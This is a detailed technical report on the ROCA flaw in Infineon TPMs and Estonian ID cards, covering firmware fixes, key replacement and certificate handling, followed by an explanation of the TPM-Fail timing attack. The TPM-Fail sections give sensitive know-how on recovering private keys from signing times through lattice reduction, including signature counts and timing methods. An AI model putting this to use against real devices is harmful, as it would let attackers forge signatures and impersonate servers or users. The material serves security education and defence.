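| SLB 9665 | 2.0 | 5.00, 5.40, 5.50, 5.51, 5.60, 5.61 | 5.62 | October 2017 |
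| SLB 9670 | 2.0 | 7.10, 7.40, 7.60, 7.61 | 7.62 | October 2017 |

Infineon told customers they could also update chips already in use. Nemec and colleagues had assumed that this was usually impossible and expected organisations to replace whole laptops. Infineon continued to offer chips with the old firmware, although it advised against using them.

### Whether the endorsement keys were weak

The damage to attestation depends largely on whether the EK is weak. An owner can replace a weak AK, but the owner of a TPM 1.2 with a weak EK would have to replace the chip, which in practice means replacing the laptop.

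Nemec and colleagues warned that factoring an EK would destroy the basis for trusting the chip. But they did not specify which keys they had tested on each laptop, and a chip that generates weak keys can still hold a strong EK generated elsewhere. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the company generates EKs during production with a slower algorithm that does not use the flawed shortcut. Only the RSA keys that the TPM generates itself, such as those for disk encryption, are at risk.

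Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from outside the company in *TPMScan*. They studied 78 firmware versions, mostly from TPM 2.0 chips, and looked for EKs that the chips had not generated themselves. They explain that a manufacturer might want such keys to save time in production. A separate TPM chip takes seconds on average to generate an RSA key, but an unlucky search for primes can take minutes, and the whole production batch has to wait for the slowest chip. The first TPM specifications required each chip to generate its own EK, but later ones let the manufacturer generate the key on another machine and load it into the chip.

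Svenda and colleagues found the ROCA fingerprint in the 10,400 RSA keys they had that were generated by Infineon TPMs with vulnerable firmware, but not in the two EKs they had from such TPMs. Two is a very small sample. They could not run the full fingerprint test on the EKs that volunteers contributed because they had kept only the first and last two bytes to protect the volunteers' privacy.

They had far more EKs, 225, from chips with a later Infineon firmware version, 5.63. The leading bytes of these EKs followed a different pattern from those of keys generated on the chips. The pattern matched that of a Utimaco key-generating machine, which Infineon may have used in its factory. This supports Infineon's account of how it makes EKs, though only for chips with repaired firmware.

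Infineon is therefore probably right about TPM 2.0, but for TPM 1.2 there is little evidence beyond the company's word. The owner of a particular chip can settle the question for that chip by reading out the public half of its EK and running the ROCA test on it.

The repair is much easier if the EK is not weak. The manufacturer's certificate for the EK remains valid, so once the TPM has new firmware, a CA can use the existing EK to enrol a new AK.

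### From new firmware to new keys

Most owners had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to release Infineon's firmware for their model. Fujitsu's *Infineon TPM Vulnerability* gives February 2018 as the release date for the Lifebook E544 and E554, four months after the public announcement. For owners who might never get an update, Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) suggests moving critical users to other computers or accepting keys generated in software.

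On 25 October 2017, Sakkinen (2017) proposed in *Fixing CVE-2017-15361* that Linux refuse to work with any TPM that had vulnerable firmware. Another developer, Matthew Garrett, objected that computers with TPM-based disk encryption would suddenly fail to start, and that the block might also stop the tools that install the firmware update. Sakkinen dropped the idea the same day and suggested blocking only ordinary programs from using the TPM, but Peter Huewe pointed out that the update tools are ordinary programs and need the same access. The mildest option they discussed was a warning in the system log.

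After the update, the owner has to clear the TPM to remove the old keys. Clearing deletes the SRK, which makes every key encrypted under it useless, and the TPM then generates a new SRK. A detection script from Microsoft therefore compares the current firmware version with the version at the time of the last clearing. If they differ, it reports that the TPM needs to be cleared again.

The script flags version 133.32 of the SLB 9645 as vulnerable but reports 149.32 as safe, although Infineon listed both as vulnerable. An administrator who relied on the script alone could have left a chip running 149.32 unrepaired.

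Clearing a TPM stops every service that uses its keys from working until the device enrolls again. Microsoft listed nine groups of Windows services that needed attention, from BitLocker to company certificate servers, most with separate instructions. Microsoft's *Windows Hello for Business mitigation plan for vulnerability in TPM* warns that clearing a TPM can have unforeseen effects on a business, and tells administrators to first identify every application that depends on the TPM. For home users, the process is shorter. Microsoft's *Update Your Security Processor (TPM) Firmware* tells them to install the Windows update, install their manufacturer's firmware and then clear the TPM.

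Some owners of Infineon devices could avoid the firmware update. CERT/CC's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends using elliptic-curve keys, or generating RSA keys elsewhere and importing them into the device. Neither option helped much with attestation on older TPMs, because TPM 1.2 supports only RSA and an imported key can't serve as a proper AK. The CA needs proof that the key has never been outside the chip.

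### The repair on Chromebooks

On Google's Chromebooks, the repair could require a lot from users. *Trusted Platform Module firmware vulnerability*, published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome OS, lists more than 100 affected models, including every Chrome OS device with an Infineon TPM except older ones with the SLB 9635 chip.

Chrome OS used RSA keys from the TPM to protect the encrypted data on the disk. An attacker guessing the password had to use the slow TPM for every guess, unless they factored the key. Users could also keep keys in the TPM for logging in to company networks and websites. A service called Verified Access used the TPM to prove a Chromebook's identity and integrity to a network, so an attacker who factored the AK could impersonate that Chromebook from any other computer.

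Google strengthened the disk protection without changing the TPM by adding scrypt, a deliberately slow method of processing passwords, in version 60 of Chrome OS. Users received it automatically. It protects those with strong passwords even if an attacker has factored the TPM's key. According to Chromium, fixing the other two uses in software would break the link between the key and the hardware, which both were meant to provide. Only new TPM firmware could restore them.

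Google included the firmware update in Chrome OS from version 61 but did not install it automatically, because installing it reset the TPM. The reset destroyed the disk encryption keys and with them all the user's data on the device. Users had to back up their files, start a factory reset and tick a box for the firmware update. Users normally can't start this reset on Chromebooks managed by an organisation, so an administrator had to enable it first. If the power failed during installation, the Chromebook might not start again without a recovery USB stick or memory card.

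A bug in the recovery process left the old SRK in place on a small number of devices that completed the update through a recovery image. These Chromebooks had repaired firmware but still encrypted other keys under an SRK that an attacker could factor. A verifier that checked only the firmware version would not have detected the weak SRK. Starting in version 70, Chrome OS warned users with a single notification recommending another reset.

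An update that kept the user's data would have been easier to accept, and Chromium developers were working on one. Sakkinen reported that the firmware update could be built to preserve the keys stored in the TPM. But an update that preserved all keys would also preserve the weak SRK, so the data would still have to move to a new key eventually.

Chromium advised users that they could safely skip the update if they did not use network keys or Verified Access and did not need the strongest protection for their data. This was sensible advice for individual users, given the risk of a failed update, but it meant that many Chromebooks would keep vulnerable firmware indefinitely. A later owner or employer who wanted to use attestation on them would first have to repair the TPM.

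### Microsoft's interim update

Microsoft could not wait for every computer manufacturer, so it changed Windows first. With the updates it released in September and October 2017, Windows detects a vulnerable TPM, logs a warning and generates new keys in software instead of in the TPM.

Microsoft told customers to install this update before the TPM firmware. If the firmware were repaired first, Windows could no longer detect that the device had been affected, so administrators would not know which old keys to replace.

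Software keys do not have the ROCA flaw, but they are stored on the computer itself, where an attacker who controls the machine may be able to copy them. Microsoft presented this as a choice between weak keys that cannot leave the chip and strong keys that are less well protected. For attestation, software keys are not an adequate replacement, for the same reason that imported keys are not.

The update also did not change the SRK. *Analysis of Microsoft's Interim Measures against CVE-2017-15361*, a study of the Windows 10 version by Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), explains that when Windows sets up the TPM, the TPM still generates the SRK itself, so the SRK may be weak. An owner who installed only the Windows update and then cleared the TPM, hoping to get better keys, could end up with another weak SRK. The BSI considered this a potentially significant risk and concluded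 that a full repair required installing new firmware, clearing the TPM and setting it up again.

Microsoft acknowledged that its update did not reduce the risk to disks encrypted with BitLocker, but said the flaw weakened BitLocker only on computers with TPM 1.2 firmware.

### Weak keys left in company directories

An attacker could still have a usable key after a laptop was fully repaired. Windows Hello for Business lets employees sign in with a private key in the TPM. The company keeps the matching public key in Active Directory, its database of users and devices. That public key could remain in the database after an administrator removed the device.

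In December 2019, Microsoft warned that some of these leftover keys came from TPMs with the ROCA flaw. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Warns of Persistent Windows Hello for Business Orphaned Keys* describes how an attacker with an ordinary account on the network could read such a key, compute the private half and sign in as its owner, even if someone had since updated the TPM. The risk applied to directories that companies ran on their own servers, while Microsoft's cloud directory rejected leftover keys.

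Dark Reading's *Microsoft Issues Advisory for Windows Hello for Business* credits the discovery to Michael Grafnetter, a security researcher and trainer. In his slides, *Exploiting Windows Hello for Business*, Grafnetter (2019) advises companies to check all their existing keys for ROCA. He also lists two new log events in Microsoft's device registration service, one for weak keys it blocked and one for weak keys it allowed. A service can run the ROCA test on every new public key to keep out weak ones, even if the device's owner has done nothing.

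Microsoft released a tool that lists an organisation's Windows Hello keys, marks the weak ones and deletes those that no longer belong to a device. If administrators deleted a weak key that was still in use, its owner could no longer sign in normally. If the organisation also used the cloud directory, administrators had to delete the key there, or the next synchronisation would restore it.

These are login keys, but attestation keys pose the same problem. An attacker who has already computed a TPM's private attestation key can keep using it after the TPM is cleared, as long as verifiers still trust the key's certificate.

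### How many devices were repaired

There seems to be no public count of how many vulnerable TPMs received new firmware. Microsoft's tool counts the weak login keys in an organisation's own directory, but no overall total has been published. Svenda and colleagues still found vulnerable versions among the TPMs they examined, but they aimed to cover as many firmware versions as possible, so their collection is weak evidence of how common each version was.

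The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In April 2019, the firmware company 3mdeb tested two TPM modules of a model that it sold, and both generated weak keys. They contained the SLB 9665, for which Infineon had planned to deliver repaired chips from October 2017. Old stock was evidently still reaching customers 18 months later. 3mdeb promised to check its modules before shipping them, but customers who already had one had to install the update themselves. The installation took three to five minutes, but they first had to start the computer with the TPM switched off, which on these machines could mean temporarily replacing the boot firmware.

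An administrator who blogs as rudyooms observed in 2022 that companies which did not use their TPMs had not updated them, and found this out only when they needed one. The remark followed a case in which a computer with outdated firmware failed attestation during its initial setup, and the administrator had to update the TPM. That chip came from Nuvoton and had flaws other than ROCA, but owners of Infineon chips had just as little reason to update a TPM they never used.

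### What happened to the certificates

There is no public evidence that anyone revoked EK certificates because of ROCA, and revocation was unnecessary if Infineon's account of the EKs is correct.

AK certificates differ because the TPM generates the AK itself. Each certificate contains the AK's public key, so a CA could have run the ROCA test on every certificate it had issued and revoked only those with weak keys, without asking owners which chip or firmware they had. It is not publicly known whether any CA did this.

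The closest documented measure concerns Device Health Attestation, a Microsoft service that checks whether a Windows device has started securely. Companies that ran the service on their own servers could set it to accept a device based on its AK certificate. Microsoft warned that in this mode they could not trust the report from a compromised device with a vulnerable TPM. It told them to update the TPM firmware and either check the EK certificate instead or use Microsoft's cloud version of the service.

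This change let a company stop relying on all existing AK certificates at once, without finding the weak ones. It made sense only if the EKs were sound, so Microsoft appears to have accepted Infineon's assurance. Each company had to change the setting itself. If it did not, and no CA revoked the certificate, an attacker who had factored an AK could keep forging reports until the certificate expired, even if the laptop's owner had followed every step of the repair.

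## Estonia's replacement of ID card keys in 2017

Estonian citizens use the keys in their identity cards to log in to online services and sign documents. The certificates identify people rather than chips, so the keys do not attest to a device. Many of the cards contained Infineon chips with the ROCA flaw, and from October 2017 Estonia had to replace the keys on about 800,000 cards. This is the best-documented mass replacement of keys in secure chips, with official counts that nobody has published for TPMs.

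The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2021) explains that each card holds two key pairs. The holder enters one PIN to log in with the first key and another to sign with the second. Under European rules, the signature is equal to a handwritten one. An attacker who computed the private keys could log in and sign as the holder without the card or either PIN.

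### How many cards had weak keys

Estonia kept its citizens' certificates in a public directory searchable by identity number. Nemec and colleagues looked up 130,152 randomly selected citizens, about a tenth of the population, and found 71,417 weak keys, or 55%. They also sampled 4,414 e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, and every one had a weak key. They found no weak keys among 30,471 users of mobile-ID, a service that keeps the keys on a phone's SIM card.

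The researchers could not do the same for other countries. They found two Slovak identity cards with weak keys, but without a directory they could not tell whether all Slovak cards had the flaw or only one production series.

An attacker could just as easily have used the Estonian directory to look up a chosen person's public key, then factored it. Factoring one of these 2048-bit keys would have cost about $20,000 on average at 2017 prices for rented computing.

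### From the first warning to the suspension

The official timeline starts on 30 August 2017, when the researchers informed Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), which told the public on 5 September. RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000, all issued since October 2014, and called the risk theoretical. RIA had also restricted access to the directory, which made it harder to collect public keys in bulk but did not protect keys that someone had already downloaded.

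Estonia had received earlier warnings. The Postimees investigation *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions* reports that Infineon told the card maker Gemalto about the flaw on 14 June, and Gemalto spoke to Estonian officials the next day. Austria had shut down similar cards on 9 June, and letters about this reached the Estonian authorities ten days later. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that RIA looked at the Austrian tip and decided it did not concern Estonia's cards. The Estonian agencies said Gemalto had given them very vague information.

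The detailed warning came partly through a personal contact. Petr Svenda, one of the researchers, wondered why Estonia had done nothing and talked to an RIA employee he knew from a software project, who suggested sending the agency more specific data. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) acknowledges that the vendors and the international warning systems had failed to alert the country. Those systems are designed for incidents that have already had an effect, so they are poorly suited to a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

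Estonians also use the cards to vote online, and the country held local elections in October 2017. It kept online voting and its other electronic services open. The e-Governance Academy's *How to manage massive but theoretical ID-card security risk?* reports that the authorities considered the risk extremely small. The cost of factoring supports that judgement for large-scale fraud, because an attacker would have to factor a separate key for each stolen identity. Factoring a thousand keys would have cost about $20 million at the average rental price. The cost was less reassuring for a single person whom someone had a strong reason to impersonate.

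On 16 October, when the researchers announced the flaw, RIA said in *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017) that the research did not address the Estonian card and that the police saw no reason to suspend or revoke certificates. The full paper, published two weeks later, included the Estonian figures. On 3 November, the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards, suspended the certificates for 760,000 cards. Bernstein and Lange's reconstruction showed that a capable attacker could already have had a working program by then.

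### Suspension instead of revocation

Suspending a certificate is reversible and revoking it is permanent, but either one stops the card from working with any service that checks certificates properly. In Estonia, signing software checks the certificate with SK ID Solutions, the company that issues the certificates, every time someone signs. The police could therefore disable the keys centrally without collecting any cards.

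Holders of suspended cards could still obtain new keys and certificates until 31 March 2018. RIA contrasts this with other countries, which revoked the certificates. The timing mattered at least as much as the choice to suspend. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 Estonian experts, reports that immediate revocation would have disrupted health systems, tax services, document exchange within the government and financial transactions. Suspending the certificates in September would have disrupted the same services, because there was no replacement yet. By waiting until the update was ready, Estonia kept these services running but left the weak keys in use for two more months. Critics later argued that the delay and the online renewal of suspended certificates did not comply with the legal requirements for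 electronic identity.

Under Estonian law, a signature made while the signer's certificate is suspended is invalid. Earlier signatures kept their legal force. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* points out that they carry timestamps, so signers can prove that they signed before the flaw became known. But in 2019 researchers at the University of Tartu showed that someone can replace the timestamp in a signed file with a later one, because the signature does not cover it. If the suspension has ended by the later date, a signature made during it will look valid. Revocation avoids this problem because a revoked certificate never becomes valid again.

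RIA said in April 2018 that it knew of no case of anyone using the flaw to abuse a digital identity. This is fairly good evidence that no signatures were forged, since SK ID Solutions logs every validity check and a forged signature would normally leave an entry. It is much weaker evidence that no confidential files were decrypted, because holders could also receive documents encrypted to their login key, and an attacker with the private key could decrypt a copied file without contacting any server.

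### Moving the cards to elliptic-curve keys

Cybernetica, an Estonian company that helped with the repair, estimated that issuing new cards would take at least a year. The state would have had to choose a chip, program and test it, have it certified, buy the cards, and hand them out through police offices with few staff.

The alternative was to update the existing cards. Legally binding signatures require a key that the card generates itself and never releases, so Estonia could not import secure RSA keys generated elsewhere. Cybernetica also considered other RSA key lengths, but the chip could not generate 3072-bit keys, and the decision had to come before the researchers published their paper. The chip supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which ROCA does not affect. RIA concluded that Estonia would have suffered far more if the cards had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

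The engineers chose the standard curve P-384, mainly because operating systems and applications supported it best. They considered some other curves more secure, but too little software could use them.

During the update, a server replaced part of the card's software, the card generated a new key pair, and SK ID Solutions certified the public key. The new software used elliptic-curve keys instead of calling Infineon's faulty RSA routine. The cards also contain symmetric keys that the manufacturer can use to manage the cards after issue, for example to generate key pairs or reinstall software. These are not RSA keys, so ROCA did not weaken them.

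Much of the work was on software outside the card. Developers had to change the card drivers for each operating system, and service providers had to update their websites. Developers also had to redesign file encryption, which had relied on RSA. Signing software needed less work because mobile-ID had moved to elliptic curves some years earlier.

Estonia had also updated cards remotely before. The first round began in March 2016 and corrected a formatting error that would have caused future versions of Google's Chrome browser to reject the cards' certificates. The second replaced certificates that relied on SHA-1, an outdated hash function, and ended on 1 July 2017. Holders already had card readers and the necessary software, and many could renew at home.

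### How many cards Estonia renewed

The update was ready on 25 October, and renewal opened to all holders on 31 October, online and at police service points. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) says that technical problems began immediately. Cybernetica considers the distribution system the main weak point, because it could not handle so many cards at once. The police extended their opening hours and set up weekend service points in shopping centres. By 8 December, 327,000 holders had renewed since the suspension. Others turned to mobile-ID, which gained 26,000 users.

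RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives a final count of 494,000 cards renewed by the end of March and almost 300,000 others whose certificates the government revoked on 1 April. The total exceeds the 760,000 suspended cards, probably because some people had renewed before the suspension. *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017) puts renewals at around 40,000 by the evening before the suspension, which would account for most of the difference.

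RIA's 95% success rate covers only cards that people used electronically. About 62% of all affected cards received new keys. Most of the rest had not been used electronically for a year, although about 30,000 had been used at least once. The cards without new keys remained valid as identity and travel documents, so revocation had little effect on most of their holders.

### The dispute with the card maker

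Postimees put Estonia's direct costs at at least €4 million, plus at least as much again in working hours. The police initially claimed €20 million from Gemalto. Postimees reported that by summer 2018 the two sides were close to settling for around €1.5 million. It considered the state's case weak because officials had heard about the flaw in June 2017.

On 27 September 2018 the police broke off the talks and sued for €152 million. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* explains that the claim was about a different fault: Gemalto had generated some private keys outside the cards, although the contract required each card to generate its own. The police said Gemalto must have done so deliberately. Gemalto (2018) said it was surprised and had been negotiating in good faith, and called the sum disproportionate. It then filed its own action for breach of contract,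 as ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA* reports. According to the University of Tartu's account, the case ended in 2021 with a settlement in which Gemalto agreed to pay €2.2 million, about 1.4% of the claim and less than Estonia's direct costs from ROCA alone.

### Keys generated outside the cards

Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, had discovered the other fault by studying certificates from the public directory. RIA learned of it in February 2017, months before the ROCA crisis, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. It affected more than 70,000 cards. ERR News gives more than 700,000, apparently confusing it with the number of cards affected by ROCA. By May 2018, about 12,500 of the cards were still in use. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* announced that their certificates would become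 invalid on 1 June and that most holders would get a new card under warranty.

Even if a key generated outside the card is mathematically sound, someone may have kept a copy. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, reports that in several cases the manufacturer had put the same private key on different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other. A separate manufacturing fault had put corrupted RSA public keys into some certificates, and in one case the private key could be fully recovered.

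The certificates on these cards were genuine, so a service that checked them would have accepted them. But a certificate cannot prove that a key has never left its chip, because that depends on what happened in the factory. Buyers of TPMs whose EKs are generated outside the chip rely on the manufacturer in the same way. On cards with the flawed chip, a missing ROCA fingerprint shows that a key was generated elsewhere, and Nemec and colleagues had already noticed a mixture of keys generated on and off the cards.

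### What owners of anonymous, resold devices would lack

Estonia had a central register of cardholders, and one company issued all the certificates. The authorities knew which cards had the flawed chip and could write to their holders. Holders who ignored the messages lost access to services they used, which gave them a reason to renew. Anyone whose online update failed could take the card to a police service point.

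The owner of a device bought anonymously or second-hand might never hear about a flaw in it. The manufacturer might know the serial numbers of the affected chips, but not who has them now. It could still revoke the chips' certificates, but the owner might then learn of the flaw only when a service rejected the device.

Renewal would also be harder for a device whose only proof of identity is the weak key, because a server cannot tell the real device from an attacker who has computed the key. Estonia's cards had separate management keys, and the police could compare a cardholder with the photograph on the card. An anonymous device would need a second, unaffected key from the factory, or someone would have to inspect it in person.

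## TPM-Fail: recovering signing keys from the time a TPM takes

Estonia fixed the ROCA problem in its identity cards by switching them to elliptic-curve keys. But when such keys are used for ECDSA, they are safe only if the nonce the chip generates for each signature also stays secret. In November 2019, Moghimi and colleagues announced that the signing times of two common kinds of TPM revealed part of each nonce. An attacker who timed enough signatures could compute the private key.

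The TPM-Fail attack works on Intel's fTPM, which Lenovo, Dell, HP and other manufacturers build into their computers, and on a separate TPM chip from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST). It takes minutes or hours on an ordinary computer. The attacker must get the target TPM to produce many signatures and measure how long each one takes, whereas ROCA requires only the public key.

### Why some signatures finish early

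To sign, the chip multiplies the curve's starting point P by the nonce k. It works through the binary digits of k from left to right, because k has about 256 of them and adding P to itself k times would take too long. It starts with P at the first 1. For each later digit, it doubles the current point, then adds P if the digit is 1. For k = 23, which is 10111 in binary, the chip computes P, 2P, 5P, 11P and 23P.

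The number 5 is 00101 in five-digit binary. A chip that skips the leading zeros computes 5P from P in two steps instead of four, so it finishes sooner. Cryptographers avoid this timing difference by writing constant-time code, which does the same amount of work for every nonce.

Neither company publishes its firmware, so the researchers inferred the method from the timings. The ST chip appears to skip leading zeros one at a time. Each extra zero saved about 200,000 cycles of the computer's main processor, or roughly a tenth of a millisecond.

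Intel's fTPM appears to process the nonce in groups of four bits. For each group, it doubles the current point four times, then adds a multiple of P from a precomputed table. It skips leading groups that contain only zeros, and each skipped group shortens the signing time of about 130 milliseconds by about 1.1 milliseconds. A nonce that starts with 0001 therefore takes as long as one that starts with 1111, but one that starts with 0000 is faster. The measured times form separate clusters for nonces that start with zero, one, two or three such groups.

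A fast signature therefore has an unusually small nonce. One nonce in 16 starts with four zero bits, one in 256 with eight, and one in 4,096 with twelve.

### How the researchers timed the TPMs

A TPM runs at 32 to 120 MHz and a computer's main processor at more than 2 GHz, so the processor's cycle counter can time the TPM precisely. The standard Linux TPM driver is much less precise because it waits 20 milliseconds before checking again whether the TPM has finished, and doubles the wait each time. The researchers added code to the driver that started counting cycles when the command reached the TPM and checked continuously for the result. Installing such code requires administrator rights, but a TPM's keys should be safe even from an administrator.

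They tested eight computers. Five had Intel's fTPM, and the other three had separate chips from ST, Infineon and Nuvoton.

The attacker starts with a TPM whose private key d they already know, which can be in their own computer of the same model as the target. Using d and the signing equation, they can compute the nonce of every signature and learn which signing times go with which number of leading zeros in the nonce. The attacker then collects signatures and their signing times from the target, keeps the fast ones, and computes the target's key from them.

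### From short nonces to the private key

The signing equation is s = k⁻¹(H(m) + dr) mod n. Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by s gives

k = s⁻¹H(m) + s⁻¹rd mod n

The attacker knows everything here except k and d. For signature number i, let A_i = −s_i⁻¹r_i mod n and B_i = −s_i⁻¹H(m_i) mod n. The equation becomes

k_i + A_i d + B_i = 0 mod n

Each signature gives the attacker one equation and one new unknown, the nonce. Since the private key is also unknown, there is always one more unknown than there are equations, so ordinary algebra can't recover the key. The timing provides the missing information by showing which nonces are small.

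The earlier ECDSA example shows how this helps. It had n = 23 and d = 7, and its signature had H(m) = 10, k = 5, r = 3 and s = 20. These values give A = 1 and B = 11, so k + Ad + B = 5 + 1 × 7 + 11 = 23, which is 0 mod 23. The nonce k = 5 is 00101 in binary. An attacker who learns from the timing that it starts with two zeros knows that k is between 1 and 7. Since k = 12 − d mod 23, the private key d must be between 5 and 11.

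Suppose the same key produces a second fast signature, with H(m) = 17, r = 5 and s = 2. This gives A = 9 and B = 3. The attacker can now compute both nonces for each remaining candidate:

| Candidate for d | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nonce | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second nonce | 21 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 8 | 22 | 13 |

Both nonces lie between 1 and 7 only if d = 7, so two fast signatures are enough to determine the key.

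A real key has about 2^256 candidates, far too many to list, but the same reasoning shows roughly how many signatures the attacker needs. Each nonce that starts with four zero bits rules out 15 of every 16 candidates, so after 64 such signatures only about one should remain, because 16^64 = 2^256. With eight zero bits per nonce, 32 signatures should be enough, and with twelve, about 22.

The attacker still has to find the remaining candidate without trying every possible one. This is the hidden number problem, which Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan formulated in 1996. They showed that lattice reduction can solve it.

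In the small example, the two A values form one row, (1, 9), and the two B values form another, (11, 3). Multiplying the first row by d = 7 and adding the second gives (18, 66). Subtracting multiples of 23 from each number then leaves (−5, −3), the negatives of the two nonces. The correct d thus combines two rows of ordinary-looking numbers into one row of small numbers.

For t signatures, the attacker builds a larger table in the same way:

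```
n    0    ...  0    0     0
0    n    ...  0    0     0
...
0    0    ...  n    0     0
A_1  A_2  ...  A_t  K/n   0
B_1  B_2  ...  B_t  0     K
```

K is an upper limit for the short nonces, about 2^252 if they start with four zeros. The lattice consists of every row the attacker can make by adding and subtracting whole multiples of these rows. One of them is d times the A row plus the B row, minus suitable multiples of n:

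(−k_1, −k_2, ..., −k_t, Kd/n, K)

No number in this row is larger than K. With enough short nonces, this makes the row unusually short, and lattice reduction searches for such rows. If the nonces had ordinary lengths, many other rows would be about as short. Once the row is found, the attacker reads d from its second-to-last number and checks it against the public key.

Nonces are never negative, so the researchers improved the method by subtracting K/2 from each one. The values then lie between −K/2 and K/2 instead of between 0 and K, which halves their largest possible absolute value. This has about the same effect as knowing one more bit of the nonce for each signature.

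If the attacker mistakes a long nonce for a short one when sorting the signatures, the row is no longer short and the calculation can fail. When the timings are noisy, the attacker therefore picks random subsets of the fast signatures and repeats the calculation until one subset contains no mistakes.

### The number of signatures needed

On Intel's fTPM, 78 signatures with four leading zeros gave the researchers a 92% chance of recovering the key. Only one nonce in 16 starts with four zeros, so the attacker has to collect about

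78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures.

Nonces with more zeros reveal more about the key but are rarer. With eight zeros, about 35 signatures are enough, but the attacker has to collect almost 9,000 to find them. With twelve zeros, 23 are enough, but the attacker would have to collect about 94,000. Four zeros are therefore the best choice when the timing is precise.

The researchers' test computer produced about 385 signatures a minute, so 1,248 took a little over three minutes. The lattice calculation took another minute or less. The total of four minutes in the paper's table of results is therefore more plausible than the less than two minutes in its abstract.

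### The five key recoveries

Moghimi and colleagues list five successful attacks:

| Attacker's access | TPM | Signature scheme | Signatures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Intel fTPM | ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator | Intel fTPM | ECSchnorr | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Administrator | ST chip | ECDSA | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel fTPM | ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
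| VPN client on a local network | Intel fTPM | ECDSA | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

ECSchnorr, another elliptic-curve signature scheme, uses a secret nonce too. The researchers timed it by repeatedly asking the fTPM for attestation quotes, so even an AK that signs only genuine quotes is exposed.

The ST chip required far more signatures because a single leading zero in the nonce changes its signing time so little. The researchers collected 40,000 signatures and used only the fastest 35, assuming that each nonce started with at least eight zeros. About 156 of the 40,000 should have had such a nonce, so using only 35 helped avoid doubtful cases. They did not report an attack on this chip by an ordinary user or over a network.

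An ordinary user cannot change the driver and has to time signatures from a normal program, which adds delays that blur the timing clusters on Intel's fTPM. The researchers therefore accepted only signatures in a narrow range of times, which excluded more than nine-tenths of those with four leading zeros. As a result, the attack needed 15,042 signatures instead of about 1,200.

The figures for the ordinary user and the VPN client are estimates of the minimum. In those two experiments, the researchers collected about 219,000 and 198,000 signatures, recovered the key from a small part of each set, and calculated how many an attacker would have needed to collect.

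### The attack over a network

A virtual private network (VPN) gives remote users an encrypted connection to a private network, such as their employer's. The researchers set up a server with strongSwan, an open-source VPN program that can keep its login key in a TPM. When a client connects, the TPM signs data that includes a random number from the client, and the signature proves to the client that it has reached the right server.

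About 139 times a minute, the malicious client connected to the server, measured how long it took to return a signature, saved the signature and disconnected. The noise was now so strong that the researchers kept only 153 of the roughly 774 signatures whose nonces should have started with eight zero bits. They needed 34 of these, so an attacker would have to collect 34 × 256 × 774/153, or about 44,000 signatures. Looking for nonces that started with four zero bits would have taken about 71,000, because those were even harder to tell apart from the rest.

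Anyone with the recovered key can pose as the VPN server. This is the most alarming of the five results because the attacker needs no account on the server and no access to the machine.

The client and server were on the same local network, connected by a single switch. In *Remote Timing Attacks on TPMs, AKA TPM-Fail*, Moghimi compares the 1.1-millisecond difference between clusters with typical network delays. A round trip averaged 0.7 milliseconds on the local network and 19.3 milliseconds to a public server on the internet. Only variation in the delay hinders the attack, because the attacker compares signing times with each other and a constant delay would affect them all equally. Internet delays do vary, and the researchers did not demonstrate the attack over the internet. They considered local company networks and cloud data centres more promising for an attacker because connections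 there are steadier.

The researchers also tested a server that did nothing but sign on request. Over the same kind of network, they recovered its key from 1,248 signatures in less than four minutes, as quickly as an attacker with administrator access to the machine could. Most of the extra noise in the VPN attack therefore probably came from the VPN software rather than the network.

### Which keys the researchers recovered

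Most of the recovered keys were test keys. The researchers first loaded known keys into the TPMs, which made the nonces easy to study. They then had the Intel and ST TPMs generate keys internally, recovered these unknown keys, and checked the results against the public keys.

The VPN server's key was an AK that Intel's fTPM had generated. Its certificate was self-signed, so no CA had verified that the key was in a genuine TPM. The researchers used the AK for VPN login and did not try to deceive an attestation service.

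The researchers did not recover any EK installed at the factory. The attack needs signatures, which a personal computer's EK normally cannot make. Most EKs are also RSA keys. The researchers found that RSA signing time varied with the key on the Intel and Nuvoton TPMs, but this revealed only a few bits, far too few to recover the key. An elliptic-curve EK that can sign, as a server or router might have, could in principle be vulnerable.

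The administrator attack may matter more for attestation than the network attack, because the verifier often needs protection against the machine's own administrator. An administrator whose Intel fTPM had a certified ECDSA AK could have extracted the key within minutes and then forged quotes.

Few Windows users had such keys. Microsoft (2019) stated that no Windows system used ECDSA in the TPM, though other companies' software might. The exposed keys belonged to programs that requested elliptic-curve keys, such as strongSwan, and to any attestation service that did the same.

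Intel's fTPM had the same leak on BN-256, a curve used for ECDAA. This form of attestation lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. The researchers tested the curve with ordinary ECDSA signatures, which took about twice as long as on the standard curve and made the clusters even easier to distinguish. They did not report recovering an ECDAA key.

### The chips from Nuvoton and Infineon

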